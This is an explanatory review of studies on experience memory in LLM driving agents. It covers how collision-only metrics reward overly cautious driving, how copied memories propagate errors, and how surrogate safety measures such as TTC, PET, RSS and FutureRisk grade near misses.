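If caution alone can raise the collision-free rate, some of the improvement that researchers attribute to memory might come from caution. Jia and Li (2026) tested this with unusually careful controls in *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* Every method used the same driver, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Once a second, it received a description of the scene and picked one of the five Highway-env actions. Only the additional text in its prompt differed between methods.

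The main task was a motorway merge, and a run ended when the car passed the ramp or crashed. Methods with a memory first learned from eight practice sessions. Jia and Li then froze the memory and tested every method on the same 100 starting situations, so no method could benefit from easier traffic.

They also wrote three short scripts without a language model as baselines for the task. A script that always kept its speed had a collision in every run. A ten-line script meant to keep a safe gap avoided collisions in 40% of runs, and a script that chose "slower" at every step avoided them in 98%.

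The language model reached 51% without memory and 67% with a DiLu-style memory. Jia and Li had to rebuild DiLu's memory for their own setup, and the 67% comes from the best of ten sets of practice sessions. Even for that set, the gain over no memory was only marginally significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.073).

Then they replaced the memory with filler text that was explicitly unrelated to the task and contained no advice. The filler was long enough that the model processed as much text per decision as with their most elaborate memory, including the text which that memory used in separate calls and never showed to the driver. With this filler, the model avoided collisions in 80% of runs, significantly more than with the DiLu-style memory. Three other fillers gave between 59% and 73%, and the 73% came from a shorter one that matched only the amount of text the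 driver saw. A developer who saw the rate climb from 51% to 80% could easily believe that the agent had learned something about merging.

The filler seems to have made the model brake earlier. The share of "slower" among its first decisions rose from 33% to 45%. Jia and Li call this a pattern in the behaviour, not a proven mechanism, because the length, style and position of the text may all have mattered.

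A single added instruction, 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, worked better than any of this. It told the model to drive defensively and to prefer "slower" when uncertain. The model then avoided collisions in 98% of runs, the same rate as the script. It also behaved like the script, choosing "slower" in 99.9% of its decisions, although that preference was meant only for moments of uncertainty.

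### Putting a price on slowness

Jia and Li defined a second score before they ran the test, to separate good driving from slow driving. A run counts as *safe-and-swift* if the car does not collide, does not run out of time, and averages at least 90% of the speed of the model without memory. That model averaged 24.2 metres per second, so the minimum is about 21.8.

| Text added to the prompt | Runs without a collision | Average speed (m/s) | Safe-and-swift runs |
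|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 24.2 | 40% |
| DiLu-style memory | 67% | 25.6 | 67% |
| Memory of how vehicles moved over several seconds | 66% | 23.2 | 45% |
| The previous four scenes | 75% | 22.5 | 31% |
| Irrelevant filler | 80% | 22.3 | 29% |
| Best rulebooks | 97–98% | 21.0 | 0% |

The rulebooks in the last row also use experience. A language model condenses the practice sessions into at most eight rules, all of which the driver sees at every decision. Depending on the practice sessions, between 3% and 98% of runs had no collision. In the cases with the most collision-free runs, the rules made the driver choose "slower" for 78% to 100% of its first five decisions. Its speed and the length of its runs then matched those of the script that always slows down, and none of its runs was fast enough to count as safe-and-swift.

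The DiLu-style memory is the exception in this table. With it, the model drove faster than it did without any memory, and every run that avoided a collision was also safe-and-swift, so slowing down cannot explain the improvement. However, the model also followed other vehicles unusually closely.

The drop from 98% to zero partly reflects where the threshold lies. The rulebook drivers missed it by 0.8 metres per second, and the reference speed comes from a driver that crashed in about half its runs. A car travelling at 21.0 metres per second, or about 76 kilometres per hour, would hardly obstruct motorway traffic. The rulebook runs lasted 16.9 seconds on average and covered about 355 metres, which would take 14.7 seconds at 24.2 metres per second. The slow driver therefore lost about two seconds per merge and avoided nearly all of the crashes, which most passengers would be happy with. The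 score is good evidence that the rulebooks succeeded through caution, but it doesn't show that caution was a mistake at this merge.

### A test that requires both survival and progress

Jia and Li designed their second test so that constant caution fails. The car follows another vehicle, which is either harmless or about to brake hard. The dangerous kind gives a warning by briefly slowing and recovering twice, a few seconds before it brakes hard. Jia and Li arranged the positions so that a driver cannot identify the kind of vehicle ahead from a single snapshot taken before the hard braking, and has to remember whether it slowed twice.

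To pass, the car must avoid a collision and reach a point it cannot reach by driving slowly throughout. A script that knew in advance which kind of vehicle it was following passed every time. This proves the manoeuvre is possible, but not that a driver could work out the danger from the warning alone.

Each method drove 20 dangerous and 20 harmless episodes. None of the language-model drivers passed a single dangerous one, with or without memory. They failed in different ways:

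- With one set of practice sessions, the DiLu-style memory crashed in all 20 dangerous episodes and passed all 20 harmless ones.
- With another set, the same design never crashed and ran out of time in every episode.
- A driver that saw the previous four scenes, including both warnings, survived all 20 dangerous episodes but did not get far enough in any of them. It passed 9 of the 20 harmless ones.
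- The rulebook driver ran out of time in all 40.

The two versions of the DiLu-style memory show how badly a collision count can mislead. The aggressive version finished 20 of its 40 episodes without a collision, and the timid version finished all 40. If success also requires progress, the aggressive version's success rate stays at 50%, while the timid version's falls from 100% to zero. Neither version drives acceptably, but under the no-accident rule every decision the timid version made would qualify for storage.

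These experiments are limited to one simple simulator, a small and now old model, and one decision per second. With Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open-weight model from Meta, every method avoided collisions in at least 90% of merges, which left little room for a memory to help. In a small exploratory test with 20 runs per setting, the DiLu-style memory raised the collision-free rate by 40 percentage points at one decision every two seconds but lowered it by 30 points at three decisions per second. Newer models will not change the 98% for the script that always slows down, because the script doesn't use a language model. However, that result depends on Highway-env, where "slower" still means more than 70 kilometres per hour and the other vehicles react.

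### When caution is right

Caution is often what we want from an autonomous car. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 56 metres to stop from 30 metres per second, but only 28 metres from 21. The slowest drivers in Jia and Li's merge test also had better safety margins, since their time to collision never fell below 2 seconds. If a driver crashes in half its merges at normal speed, it should slow down until it can merge properly.

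Slowing down is right when it gives the driver room or information it needs. The view may be blocked, a merging car may not have committed to a gap, or the vehicle ahead may be tapping its brakes for no visible reason. These reasons to slow down go away after a few seconds, and a good driver then speeds up again. The script that passed the braking test did this, but the timid drivers stayed slow behind harmless vehicles too.

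Caution becomes a problem when it shifts the danger to other people. Jaeger and colleagues describe how CARLA's route planner makes Roach change lanes at fixed points. If another vehicle occupies the target lane, the car has to stop and wait, even on a motorway. They call this dangerous because it disrupts traffic and may lead to rear-end collisions. If the car behind brakes in time but the one after it does not, the crash doesn't involve the ego vehicle, and its session still counts as accident-free. *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about drives that avoid contact only because the surrounding road users respond well.

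A robotaxi can also delay other people without touching anything, for example by blocking a street. In the extreme case, which roboticists have long called the freezing robot problem, the surroundings become so complicated that a robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that the problem starts well before the robot stops completely, and gives the example of an autonomous vehicle creeping across an intersection. It cites one crowd experiment in which performance was already three times worse at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots did not freeze completely until the density reached 0.55.

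A collision count cannot distinguish useful caution from harmful caution, because both usually end without a crash. Suppose an agent brakes once for a lorry drifting out of its lane and once on an empty road. Under the no-accident rule, both decisions go into the agent's memory as "decelerate", each with a written explanation of why it was safe.

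## What happens when accepted choices are copied

A stored mistake can affect many later drives. Suppose the memory contains a decision to brake on an empty road. The next time the road is empty, the agent retrieves that decision as a worked example and may well brake again. Nothing hits the car, so the new decision can enter the memory too. A later search finds two examples that seem to confirm each other, although the second is a copy of the first.

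Copying does not make every error more common. That depends on how often the copies pass the acceptance rule. As a simple model, suppose an agent copies choices in proportion to their share of the memory, and only the choices that pass the rule form the next memory. If timid choices pass with probability $a$ and bold ones with probability $b$, then after $n$ rounds

$$\text{odds of timid}_n=\text{odds of timid}_0\times\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^n$$

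In the earlier example, 98% of sessions with the timid choice ended without a crash, compared with 70% for the bold one, so each round of copying multiplies the ratio of timid to bold choices by 1.4. The timid share rises from 50% to 58% after one round, 84% after five and 97% after ten. The bad choices that lead to a crash only 2% of the time become rarer, but halving their share takes 39 rounds. Real memories change more slowly because they keep old pairs and the agent doesn't copy every time.

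Deleting the original mistake may not help if it has already been copied. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a loop they call error reproduction. A wrong lesson stored in memory influences what the agent does, the record of that run goes into the memory, and a language model later draws the same lesson from the record. The researchers tested agents on text-based household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. In one comparison, a model wrote advice for each task, and the only difference was whether the agent kept the advice afterwards. Keeping it lowered the success rate in all four settings, by 3 to 28 percentage points.

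The direct evidence for the loop is weaker. In most of the six settings, lessons that descended from a harmful one were more often harmful. But a lesson counted as "harmful" if runs using it succeeded less often, so lessons for hard tasks would show the same pattern even if they did no harm.

### How closely agents follow their examples

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of this problem that includes a driving agent. It covers three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about health records, another detects attacks on computer networks, and the third, AgentDriver, plans a car's path for the next three seconds. AgentDriver planned paths for 2,000 cases from the nuScenes recordings. For each one, it retrieved the most similar case in its memory, judged by the car's motion, recent path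 and goal. The memory began with 180 examples of human driving.

To measure how closely an agent follows its examples, Xiong and colleagues compared two similarities. Input similarity describes how close the new situation is to the retrieved one. Output similarity describes how close the two answers are. For paths $v_1$ and $v_2$ it is

$$\text{output similarity}=\exp\left(-\lVert v_1-v_2\rVert^2\right)$$

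which is 1 for identical paths and approaches 0 as they diverge. For the health-records agent, the team used a plagiarism detector on the stored and new code. In all three agents, the two similarities rose together, which the team calls the *experience-following property*. AgentDriver showed it with the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 as well.

This correlation alone does not prove that AgentDriver copies. Two nearly identical situations usually call for nearly the same path, so a driver with no memory could produce a similar pattern. The paper also describes the measure inconsistently. Its main text compares the new path with the retrieved one, but its appendix compares the new path with the one the human driver took, which would measure accuracy instead of imitation.

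### Four rules for adding memories

Xiong and colleagues then ran each agent with four acceptance rules, all starting from the same memory. A path counted as a success if it was, on average, less than 2.5 metres from the human driver's path.

| Rule | What AgentDriver adds to its memory | Success rate | Final number of memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed memory | Nothing | 40.5% | 180 |
| Add everything | Every path it plans | 32.5% | 2,125 |
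| Language model as judge | Paths that the judge approves | 37.0% | 1,161 |
| Strict check | Paths less than 2.5 metres from the human one on average | 50.9% | 1,178 |

Storing everything made the driver worse than storing nothing new. With the strict check, its success rate kept rising over the run.

The judge and the strict check accepted almost the same number of new paths, 981 and 998, so the 14-point gap between them must come from which paths they accepted. The driver with the judge succeeded in only about 741 cases, which means that at least 240 of the paths the judge accepted, roughly a quarter, had failed the strict test.

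The strict check also performed best for the other two agents, though by only about 3 points for the network agent. For the health-records agent, even the weaker automatic check did far better than a fixed memory (31.4% versus 16.9%), so an imperfect filter can still be useful.

### How errors spread

The team's next experiment gives better evidence of copying. For each rule, they ran a second version of AgentDriver that retrieved the same past cases, but with the human driver's path in place of the stored one. The situations were identical, so any difference in success had to come from the paths.

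Under every rule, the ordinary version immediately fell behind the version with human paths. The gap widened over time when the agent stored everything or relied on the judge. Under the strict check, the ordinary version gradually caught up and moved ahead after roughly 2,000 cases. Xiong and colleagues call the damage *error propagation*, in which the agent copies a flawed path, stores the result, and then copies that result.

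The widening gap fits this account but does not prove it. The memory starts with human paths and fills up with the agent's own, so flawed examples become more common even if no error is ever copied twice. In another test, the team added random errors to the 180 human paths and let nothing new into the memory. Success still dropped rapidly within 500 cases, which shows that flawed examples do harm even when the agent's own errors never enter the memory.

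A stored answer can also be correct and still be a poor example. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the study, warns that some "seemingly correct executions" have little value as experience or even mislead the agent. Developers can use the results of later tasks to identify these executions and decide which stored pairs to delete.

### What the strict check measured

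None of these experiments tested the no-accident rule. The strict check compared each planned path with what a human driver had done, so it could reject a safe path or accept a dangerous one. For example, a path with an average error of just under 2.5 metres to the side would pass, even though it would put a car almost entirely in the next lane. The test was also open-loop, so a bad path never led to a crash or even to a more difficult situation.

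The strict check also had an advantage because it used the same 2.5-metre threshold as the success measure, so the agent kept exactly the paths that the test counted as successes. The result shows that reliable selection helps, but a developer could not apply this check without a recording of the right answer for every new situation.

The language-model judge applied the rule closest to the no-accident rule. It was instructed to check whether the path led generally towards the goal, stayed on drivable ground and avoided collisions, and to allow small or partial movements. The driver did worse with this judge than with a fixed memory. This suggests that lenient rules in general may work poorly, but the judge had to predict collisions from a written description, whereas a simulator detects them reliably.

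### Lucky successes and unlucky failures

A rule based on outcomes stores some bad choices that happened to end well and prompts corrections of some good choices that happened to end badly. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) compared how these two errors affected 11 recent language models, though not in driving.

Each of 256 invented tasks offered two tools, one of which had a clearly better record over hundreds of past runs. A scripted run used one of the tools and either succeeded or failed by chance. The model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson along with the full record and picked a tool.

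Lucky successes did almost no harm, but unlucky failures did far more. After the worse tool had succeeded, the models chose it in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. After the better tool had failed, they switched to the worse one in 11.6% of cases with the lesson and 0.4% with the irrelevant note. The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never switched, while Qwen 3.8 Max switched in 39% of cases.

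This suggests that DiLu's corrections after a crash, which assume that the agent's decision was wrong, could be a bigger problem than its lucky successes. When Nakayashiki used the same neutral instruction after successes and failures, and told the model to say so if nothing needed to change, the rate of bad switches fell from 11.6% to 3.1%.

The reassuring half of the result is harder to apply to driving, because Nakayashiki's models could check each lesson against a long record of both tools, while a driving agent sees a few examples and no crash rates. The agent therefore has much less reason to doubt a lucky example. The study also tested a single lesson that the model read once, so it cannot show what happens when copies accumulate.

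### Evidence that stored successes help

Copying is also why an experience memory can work. When Wen and colleagues added 12 stored successes to DiLu's memory, the median run length rose from 10 decisions to 24.5. The lower quartile rose only from 3 to 7, so about a quarter of the runs still ended within seven seconds. Adding six corrected mistakes as well did not change the median.

Jia and Li's merge test provides more direct evidence that selection matters. When they removed curation, the step that selects which practice decisions to keep, the collision-free rate of their DiLu-style memory fell from 67% to 49%, slightly below the 51% without any memory. Like the AgentDriver results, this suggests that an unfiltered memory can be useless or even harmful.

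The advantage of curation did not carry over to another task, in which the car followed a vehicle that repeatedly braked hard and sped up again. Jia and Li tried three sets of practice sessions, with 20 test episodes for each. With the uncurated memory, the car avoided collisions in 100%, 100% and 70% of episodes. With the curated memory, it avoided them in 95% and 80% for two of the sets but only 10% for the third. Precise retrieval mattered in this task. When the curated memory matched scenes by shared words instead of meaning, the car avoided collisions in between 0% and 15% of episodes.

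### Ten memories from the same procedure

Both the 67% and the 49% come from one set of eight practice sessions. To find out how much the results depended on that set, Jia and Li gathered nine more sets in the same way and tested each resulting memory on the same 100 merges. They did this for the DiLu-style memory and for their own design, which stores how vehicles moved over several seconds.

| | DiLu-style memory | Memory of several seconds |
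|---|---|---|
| Collision-free rate, best set | 67% | 66% |
| Collision-free rate, other nine sets | 11–37% | 8–48% |
| Sets that beat no memory (51%) | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Average effect of adding memory | −20 points | −20 points |
| 95% interval for the average | −29 to −10 | −30 to −9 |

The promising results came from the luckiest of ten draws, and on average, adding a memory made the driver much worse. If a memory were as likely to help as to hurt, the chance that at most one of the ten would help is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. Ten draws are enough to establish that the average effect is negative, but not to estimate its size more than roughly.

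More practice made the results more consistent but no better. Jia and Li repeated the procedure for two of the sets with 40 sessions instead of eight. The DiLu-style memory's scores went from 67% and 28% to 54% and 60%, and neither new score differed significantly from the score without memory.

Five sets of practice sessions can be too few to show how much the results depend on which sessions happen to be drawn. The rulebooks that a language model wrote from each of the first five sets avoided collisions in 97% to 98% of runs. With five new sets, the rates were 98%, 33%, 3%, 78% and 23%.

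These findings do not refute those of Wen and colleagues. GPT-3.5 crashed within seconds without examples, so almost any sensible example could help it, whereas GPT-4o-mini already completed half of its merges, so examples could more easily make it worse. The two studies also used different roads, and Jia and Li tested their own reconstruction of DiLu's memory. Wen and colleagues compared memories of different sizes and from different sources, but they describe no second memory gathered in the same way, so it is unclear whether their 12 successes were a typical sample or a lucky one.

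### Why the draw can change the driving style

The choice of practice sessions affects whether the car finishes in time as well as whether it crashes. In the Jia and Li test where a dangerous vehicle slows briefly twice before braking hard, one set of sessions made the car with the DiLu-style memory so aggressive that it crashed in every dangerous episode, and another made it so timid that it ran out of time in every episode.

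The larger sets probably gave steadier results because a small memory is more likely to hold a lopsided mix of examples. It fills with examples of keeping speed if the practice traffic left gaps, and with advice to slow down if the traffic led to early crashes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each practice session is equally likely to leave mostly bold or mostly timid examples. The chance that at least six of eight sessions lean the same way is 29%, while the chance that at least 30 of 40 do is only 0.2%.

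Copying can then strengthen the imbalance, because the agent already uses its memory during practice, so the first few sessions influence the later ones. Jia and Li did not measure this process directly, but the rulebooks are consistent with it. With few exceptions, the sets that led the driver to choose "slower" most often in its first five decisions also had the fewest collisions.

### Checking the memory as a whole

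Within each design, the same procedure for choosing and correcting pairs produced all ten memories, yet the collision-free rate of the DiLu-style version ranged from 11% to 67%. Checking pairs one at a time cannot reveal such differences, because they depend on which pairs are in the same memory. For example, ten decisions to slow down for merging traffic may all be right, but if the memory contains no example of speeding up to take a gap, every search at a merge returns advice to slow down.

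A stricter check on each pair does not solve this. In an online shopping test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 reviewed every new lesson before it entered the agent's memory, which raised the agent's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. When the team gave lessons approved this way to a second agent, which wrote fresh advice for each task, that agent's success rate fell from 56% to 44%. A lesson that helps one agent can apparently hinder another that already has better guidance.

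Developers therefore need to test the whole memory as well as the pairs in it. They can freeze the memory, run the agent in situations it did not practise on, and compare the results with those of the same agent without a memory. The test has to measure progress as well as collisions, or a memory that makes the agent too cautious will score best. To judge the acceptance rule, developers also have to build several memories with it, since a single one may do well by chance. At DiLu's original speed of 5 to 10 seconds per decision, testing ten memories on 100 merges each would take about 18 to 36 hours if the merges were run one after another. An agent that keeps adding to its memory would need repeated tests, because each result applies only to the memory as it was when tested.

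## Measuring how close a drive came to an accident

A junction can be dangerous for years before enough people crash there to show it, so since the 1970s traffic engineers have also measured how close road users come to colliding. A number computed from their motion for this purpose is called a *surrogate safety measure*. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) describes the hierarchy of encounters behind these measures. Most encounters are ordinary interactions. In some, called conflicts, the road users are heading for a collision under some assumption about how they will move. The most severe conflicts, usually those past a chosen threshold, are near misses.

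Developers could use the same measures to decide what to store in an experience memory. A simulator already tracks every vehicle, so calculating the measures takes very little computation. They are also available for every moment of a drive, so a developer can usually see which decision was at fault. For example, when a car changes lanes into a short gap, the margin drops sharply at once, even if later braking prevents a crash.

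### Four common measures

The best-known measure is time to collision. For a car following another in the same lane, it is

$$\text{TTC}=\frac{d}{v_F-v_L}$$

where $d$ is the gap between them and $v_F$ and $v_L$ are the speeds of the follower and the leader. It has a value only while the follower is faster.

The *required deceleration* is the gentlest constant braking that would prevent contact if the follower braked at once and the leader kept its speed. Braking at a rate $a$ removes a speed difference $\Delta v$ in $\Delta v/a$ seconds, and the gap shrinks by $\Delta v^2/2a$ in that time. Setting this equal to $d$ gives

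$$a_{\text{req}}=\frac{(v_F-v_L)^2}{2d}$$

*Post-encroachment time* (PET) suits paths that cross, such as those of a turning car and a pedestrian. If the first road user leaves the shared area at time $t_1$ and the second enters it at $t_2$, then

$$\text{PET}=t_2-t_1$$

Post-encroachment time (PET) involves no prediction, but it can be measured only after the encounter is over. It is therefore useless as a warning, but it can still be used in a rule for judging finished drives.

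*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules that Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua published in 2017. It includes a minimum following distance:

$$d_{\min}=v_F\,\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_F+a\rho)^2}{2b_F}-\frac{v_L^2}{2b_L}$$

(or zero, if the result is negative). The formula describes a bad case in which the leader suddenly brakes at $b_L$, while the follower accelerates at $a$ throughout its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at only $b_F$. The first three terms add up to the distance the follower needs to stop, and the last is the leader's stopping distance.

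### An eight-metre gap at motorway speed

Suppose a car at 25 metres per second follows another at 20, with a gap of 8 metres. For RSS, suppose also that the follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4, while the leader brakes at 8. The minimum distance is then 12.5 + 0.25 + 84.5 − 25, or about 72 metres. In a single lane, PET is the time the follower needs to reach the spot the leader has just left.

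| Measure | Result | What the leader does | What the follower does |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 1.6 s | Keeps its speed | Keeps its speed |
| Required deceleration | 1.6 m/s² | Keeps its speed | Brakes at once |
| PET | 0.32 s | Has already left the spot | Keeps its speed |
| RSS minimum distance | 72 m | Brakes at 8 m/s² | Speeds up for 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s² |

Nobody has crashed, and the measures give conflicting results. The TTC of 1.6 seconds is just above the 1.5 seconds that Salah and colleagues give as a common threshold, so the situation would not count as a conflict. Braking at 1.6 metres per second squared is gentle. But a third of a second is a tiny margin, and the gap is only a ninth of the RSS distance.

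The results differ because each formula assumes a different future. If the leader keeps its speed, the follower only has to slow by 5 metres per second, which is easy if it starts immediately. After a delay of half a second, it would need to brake at 2.3 metres per second squared. After 1.5 seconds, only half a metre of the gap would be left, and it would need to brake at 25 metres per second squared, far more than an ordinary car can manage.

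If the leader brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops within 25 metres, which leaves the follower 33 metres to stop in. A follower that has equally good brakes, responds after half a second and does not accelerate in the meantime still needs 52 metres, so it would crash. The danger behind the RSS result is therefore real, but the minimum distance depends heavily on the settings. With equal brakes and no acceleration, it would be 27 metres instead of 72. None of the four formulas includes the probability that the leader will brake that hard.

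TTC and required deceleration don't reflect the danger of following a car closely at a matching speed. If both cars drove at 25 metres per second with the same 8-metre gap, the TTC would be infinite and the required deceleration zero. The RSS distance would still be 58 metres.

This weakness matters for the DiLu-style memory, because Jia and Li found that it improved at the merge but followed other vehicles more closely than any other "non-crashing" method. By "non-crashing" they presumably mean that a method didn't crash in most of its runs, since this one still crashed in a third of them. The safe-and-swift score doesn't measure distance, so it didn't reflect the tailgating either.

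All the car-following formulas also assume that the vehicles are in the same lane, which is why GPT-4's calculation for car 408 made little sense. Two-dimensional versions of TTC predict where both vehicles' outlines will be and find the first moment they overlap. According to research that Salah and colleagues review, the one-dimensional value can differ from the two-dimensional one by roughly 20%, even when the TTC is below 1.5 seconds.

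### Sorting runs that ended without a collision

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used several such measures to grade Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The researchers tested it in a simulated version of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, and gave it the exact positions of other road users, so perception errors could not affect the results. The test covered 14 situations, such as following another vehicle or turning left across traffic. The researchers left out cases that were trivial or impossible to survive and ran each of the remaining 783 cases three times.

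Autoware passed a situation if it had no collision in any run, and it passed 6 of the 14. The team then classified the collision-free runs as aggressive, assertive, normal, conservative or ultra-conservative. A PET below 1 second is aggressive, 1.5 to 2 seconds is normal, and 5 seconds or more is ultra-conservative. When the measures give different categories, the run gets the most aggressive one.

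A small margin may reflect a difficult situation instead of poor driving. The team therefore compared the lowest TTC in each run with two reference values, one for a driver who brakes immediately and one for a driver who brakes after 1.5 seconds:

$$\text{normalized TTC}=\frac{\ln \text{TTC}_{\text{instant}}-\ln \text{TTC}_{\text{actual}}}{\ln \text{TTC}_{\text{instant}}-\ln \text{TTC}_{\text{delayed}}}$$

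A car scores 0 if it does as well as the reference driver who brakes immediately, and 1 if it does as well as the one who brakes after a delay. If the minimum TTC would have been 2 seconds for the immediate driver and 1 second for the delayed one, a car whose TTC fell to 1.4 seconds would score about 0.5, which counts as normal. A score of 1.5 or more counts as aggressive.

The table shows some of the results. The categories describe how Autoware behaved before the other vehicle cleared its path or, in the first row, while it cruised behind another vehicle.

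| Situation | Runs | Collision | Aggressive | Ultra-conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 120 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 108 | 0% | 3% | 79% |
| A vehicle drifts over from the next lane | 108 | 0% | 51% | 32% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 273 | 3% | 10% | 66% |
| A vehicle turns right in front | 216 | 3% | 46% | 6% |
| A vehicle merges into a roundabout | 222 | 46% | 53% | less than 1% |

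A collision count would be the same for the first three rows. But in the third situation, Autoware's front end moved past the rear of the encroaching vehicle in 31 of the 108 runs, so the two were partly side by side. Autoware still passed the test because the vehicles never touched.

Over all 14 situations, 368 of about 1,840 collision-free runs were aggressive in this phase. Aggressive runs are not quite the same as near misses, which Liu, Wang and colleagues do not total, but their detailed results allow a stricter count for the eight situations in which they measured PET. Of the 1,086 collision-free runs in those situations, 201 had a PET below 1 second, which earlier research has treated as a serious conflict. More than half of these, 104, came from the roundabout. The count includes crossings in which Autoware went first by up to 1.7 seconds, because the scheme gives these a negative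 PET and therefore classes them as aggressive.

Some of the labels are weak evidence of how Autoware drove. Two of the three cut-in runs labeled aggressive began with the vehicles already partly side by side, before Autoware could respond. In another situation, an oncoming vehicle crossed into Autoware's lane, and Autoware did not steer away in any of the 153 runs. It avoided a collision in 44, but 24 of those ended before the vehicles met. The measure of sideways distance classed all 24 as ultra-conservative. A developer who used these categories to select memories would have to check what produced each label.

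### FutureRisk

The formulas for following another vehicle can be too strict in some situations and too lenient in others. Luo and colleagues try to solve this with FutureRisk, which combines a physical formula with a neural network. It scores a finished trajectory from 0 to 1, using the recorded movements of everyone nearby over a four-second window.

The first step estimates the *required safety time*, the margin the car should have had:

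$$\tau=t_{\text{react}}+\frac{v_{\text{close}}}{a_{\text{avail}}}+\epsilon$$

The required time is the sum of a reaction time, the time needed to bring the closing speed to zero by braking, and a small allowance for uncertainty. For the car with the eight-metre gap, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared give 1.75 seconds before the allowance, so its TTC of 1.6 seconds would fall slightly short. The network then adjusts the required time to the context, but can at most halve or double it. It also estimates how uncertain the required time is, so the result is a range of possible times with a probability for each.

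The second step estimates the *critical-event time*. Luo and colleagues define a critical event as a collision or the first moment when either road user brakes or swerves harder than the 95th percentile for that kind of encounter in the same dataset. The network divides the four seconds into 20 steps and estimates the probability that a critical event has happened by the end of each step.

FutureRisk then combines the two estimates. For each other road user $j$, it approximates the probability that the critical event comes before the required safety time has run out:

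$$R_j\approx\sum_k P(\text{required time falls in step }k)\times P(\text{critical event by step }k)$$

Suppose, in a simplified three-step example, that the required time is 1, 2 or 3 seconds with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, and that the probability of a critical event by those times is 10%, 40% and 60%. The risk is then (0.3 × 0.1) + (0.5 × 0.4) + (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.35. A final learned correction can multiply or divide the odds by up to about seven.

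The last step combines the risks from all nearby road users:

$$R=1-\prod_j(1-R_j)$$

Two vehicles with risks of 0.35 and 0.20 give a combined risk of 0.48. The combined risk rises with the number of vehicles, so Luo and colleagues compare trajectories only when the surrounding traffic is the same.

### How well FutureRisk works

Luo and colleagues first used DeepAccident, a dataset of simulated accidents, to check whether trajectories that ended in a collision got higher scores than those that did not. If one trajectory of each kind is picked at random, FutureRisk gives the one with the collision a higher score 79% of the time. The figure is 69% for the best version of TTC, 67% for PET, and 53% for RSS, which is barely above the 50% expected by chance. RSS does poorly here because a car can be closer than the RSS distance for a long time without a collision.

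The results on collision-free trajectories are less impressive. Across 6,630 of them, the correlation between each measure's score and the hardest braking or swerving in the same window was 0.28 for FutureRisk, 0.27 for the best version of TTC and 0.36 for RSS. On a second dataset, Bench2Drive, FutureRisk did best, with 0.44 against 0.32 for the next measure. This test also favours FutureRisk somewhat, because its training used the same braking and swerving signal to identify critical events. In another comparison, the paper gives a rival measure's correlation as 0.23 in a table but 0.43 in the text, so FutureRisk's 0.29 is better only if the table is right.

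In another test, the team took a trajectory that ended in a collision and moved it sideways in small steps until the car passed 6 metres from its original path. The TTC score fell from its maximum to zero between two positions 2 centimetres apart. FutureRisk changed smoothly, but by only 0.19 over the whole range. Such a small difference between a crash and ample clearance would make it hard to set a cut-off for storing memories.

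The team also compared four planners, the parts of a driving system that choose the car's path. TCP was the safest and AD-MLP the second safest by both FutureRisk and collision rate, but the two measures gave opposite rankings for UniAD and VAD. VAD collided less often than UniAD but had a higher average risk, 0.42 compared with 0.38.

Almost all of that difference came from a single clip, in which UniAD collided after 0.6 seconds and got a risk score of 0.962. VAD did not collide within the four seconds, but its distance to another vehicle fell from 57.8 to 3.4 metres, and it got 0.975. At the reported closing speed of about 4 metres per second, VAD was less than a second from contact, so its high score makes sense, and a collision count would have missed the danger. It is harder to explain why the crash scored lower. Without this clip, the two planners were practically tied. The ranking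 means little because each planner had only 13 to 15 clips, all of one type of scenario, and the other vehicles did not react.

### Do near misses predict crashes?

Measures of closeness are useful only if drivers or places with more near misses also have more crashes. The evidence is fairly good for places. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), by researchers at Google and Stanford, compares hard braking recorded through Android Auto, Google's in-car phone system, with police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Road segments with more frequent hard braking had higher crash rates. *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a similar result by Hunter and colleagues, who compared hard braking with 4.5 years of rear-end crashes at eight junctions with traffic lights. The link was strong for braking that began more than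 400 feet (about 120 metres) before the stop line.

These results do not show that near misses identify bad drivers. A blind bend causes both hard braking and crashes, whoever is driving. As evidence about a single decision, hard braking is even more ambiguous, because it may have prevented an accident.

Researchers can use *extreme value theory* to estimate the number of crashes from near misses. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a flood that nobody has yet seen, based on the high-water marks of ordinary years. Traffic researchers record the lowest time to collision (TTC) in each conflict and keep only the values below a threshold. They then fit a curve to these values and extend it to a TTC of zero, which means a crash.

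In the usual version, researchers reverse the sign of TTC so that larger numbers are more dangerous. For a threshold $u$, the probability that a conflict beyond the threshold is a crash is

$$R=\left(1-\frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ describes the spread of the values and $\xi$ the shape of the curve's tail. (With a threshold of 1.5 seconds, $u$ is −1.5.) A junction with many conflicts should then have more crashes than one with few, so the yearly estimate also depends on how many conflicts occur.

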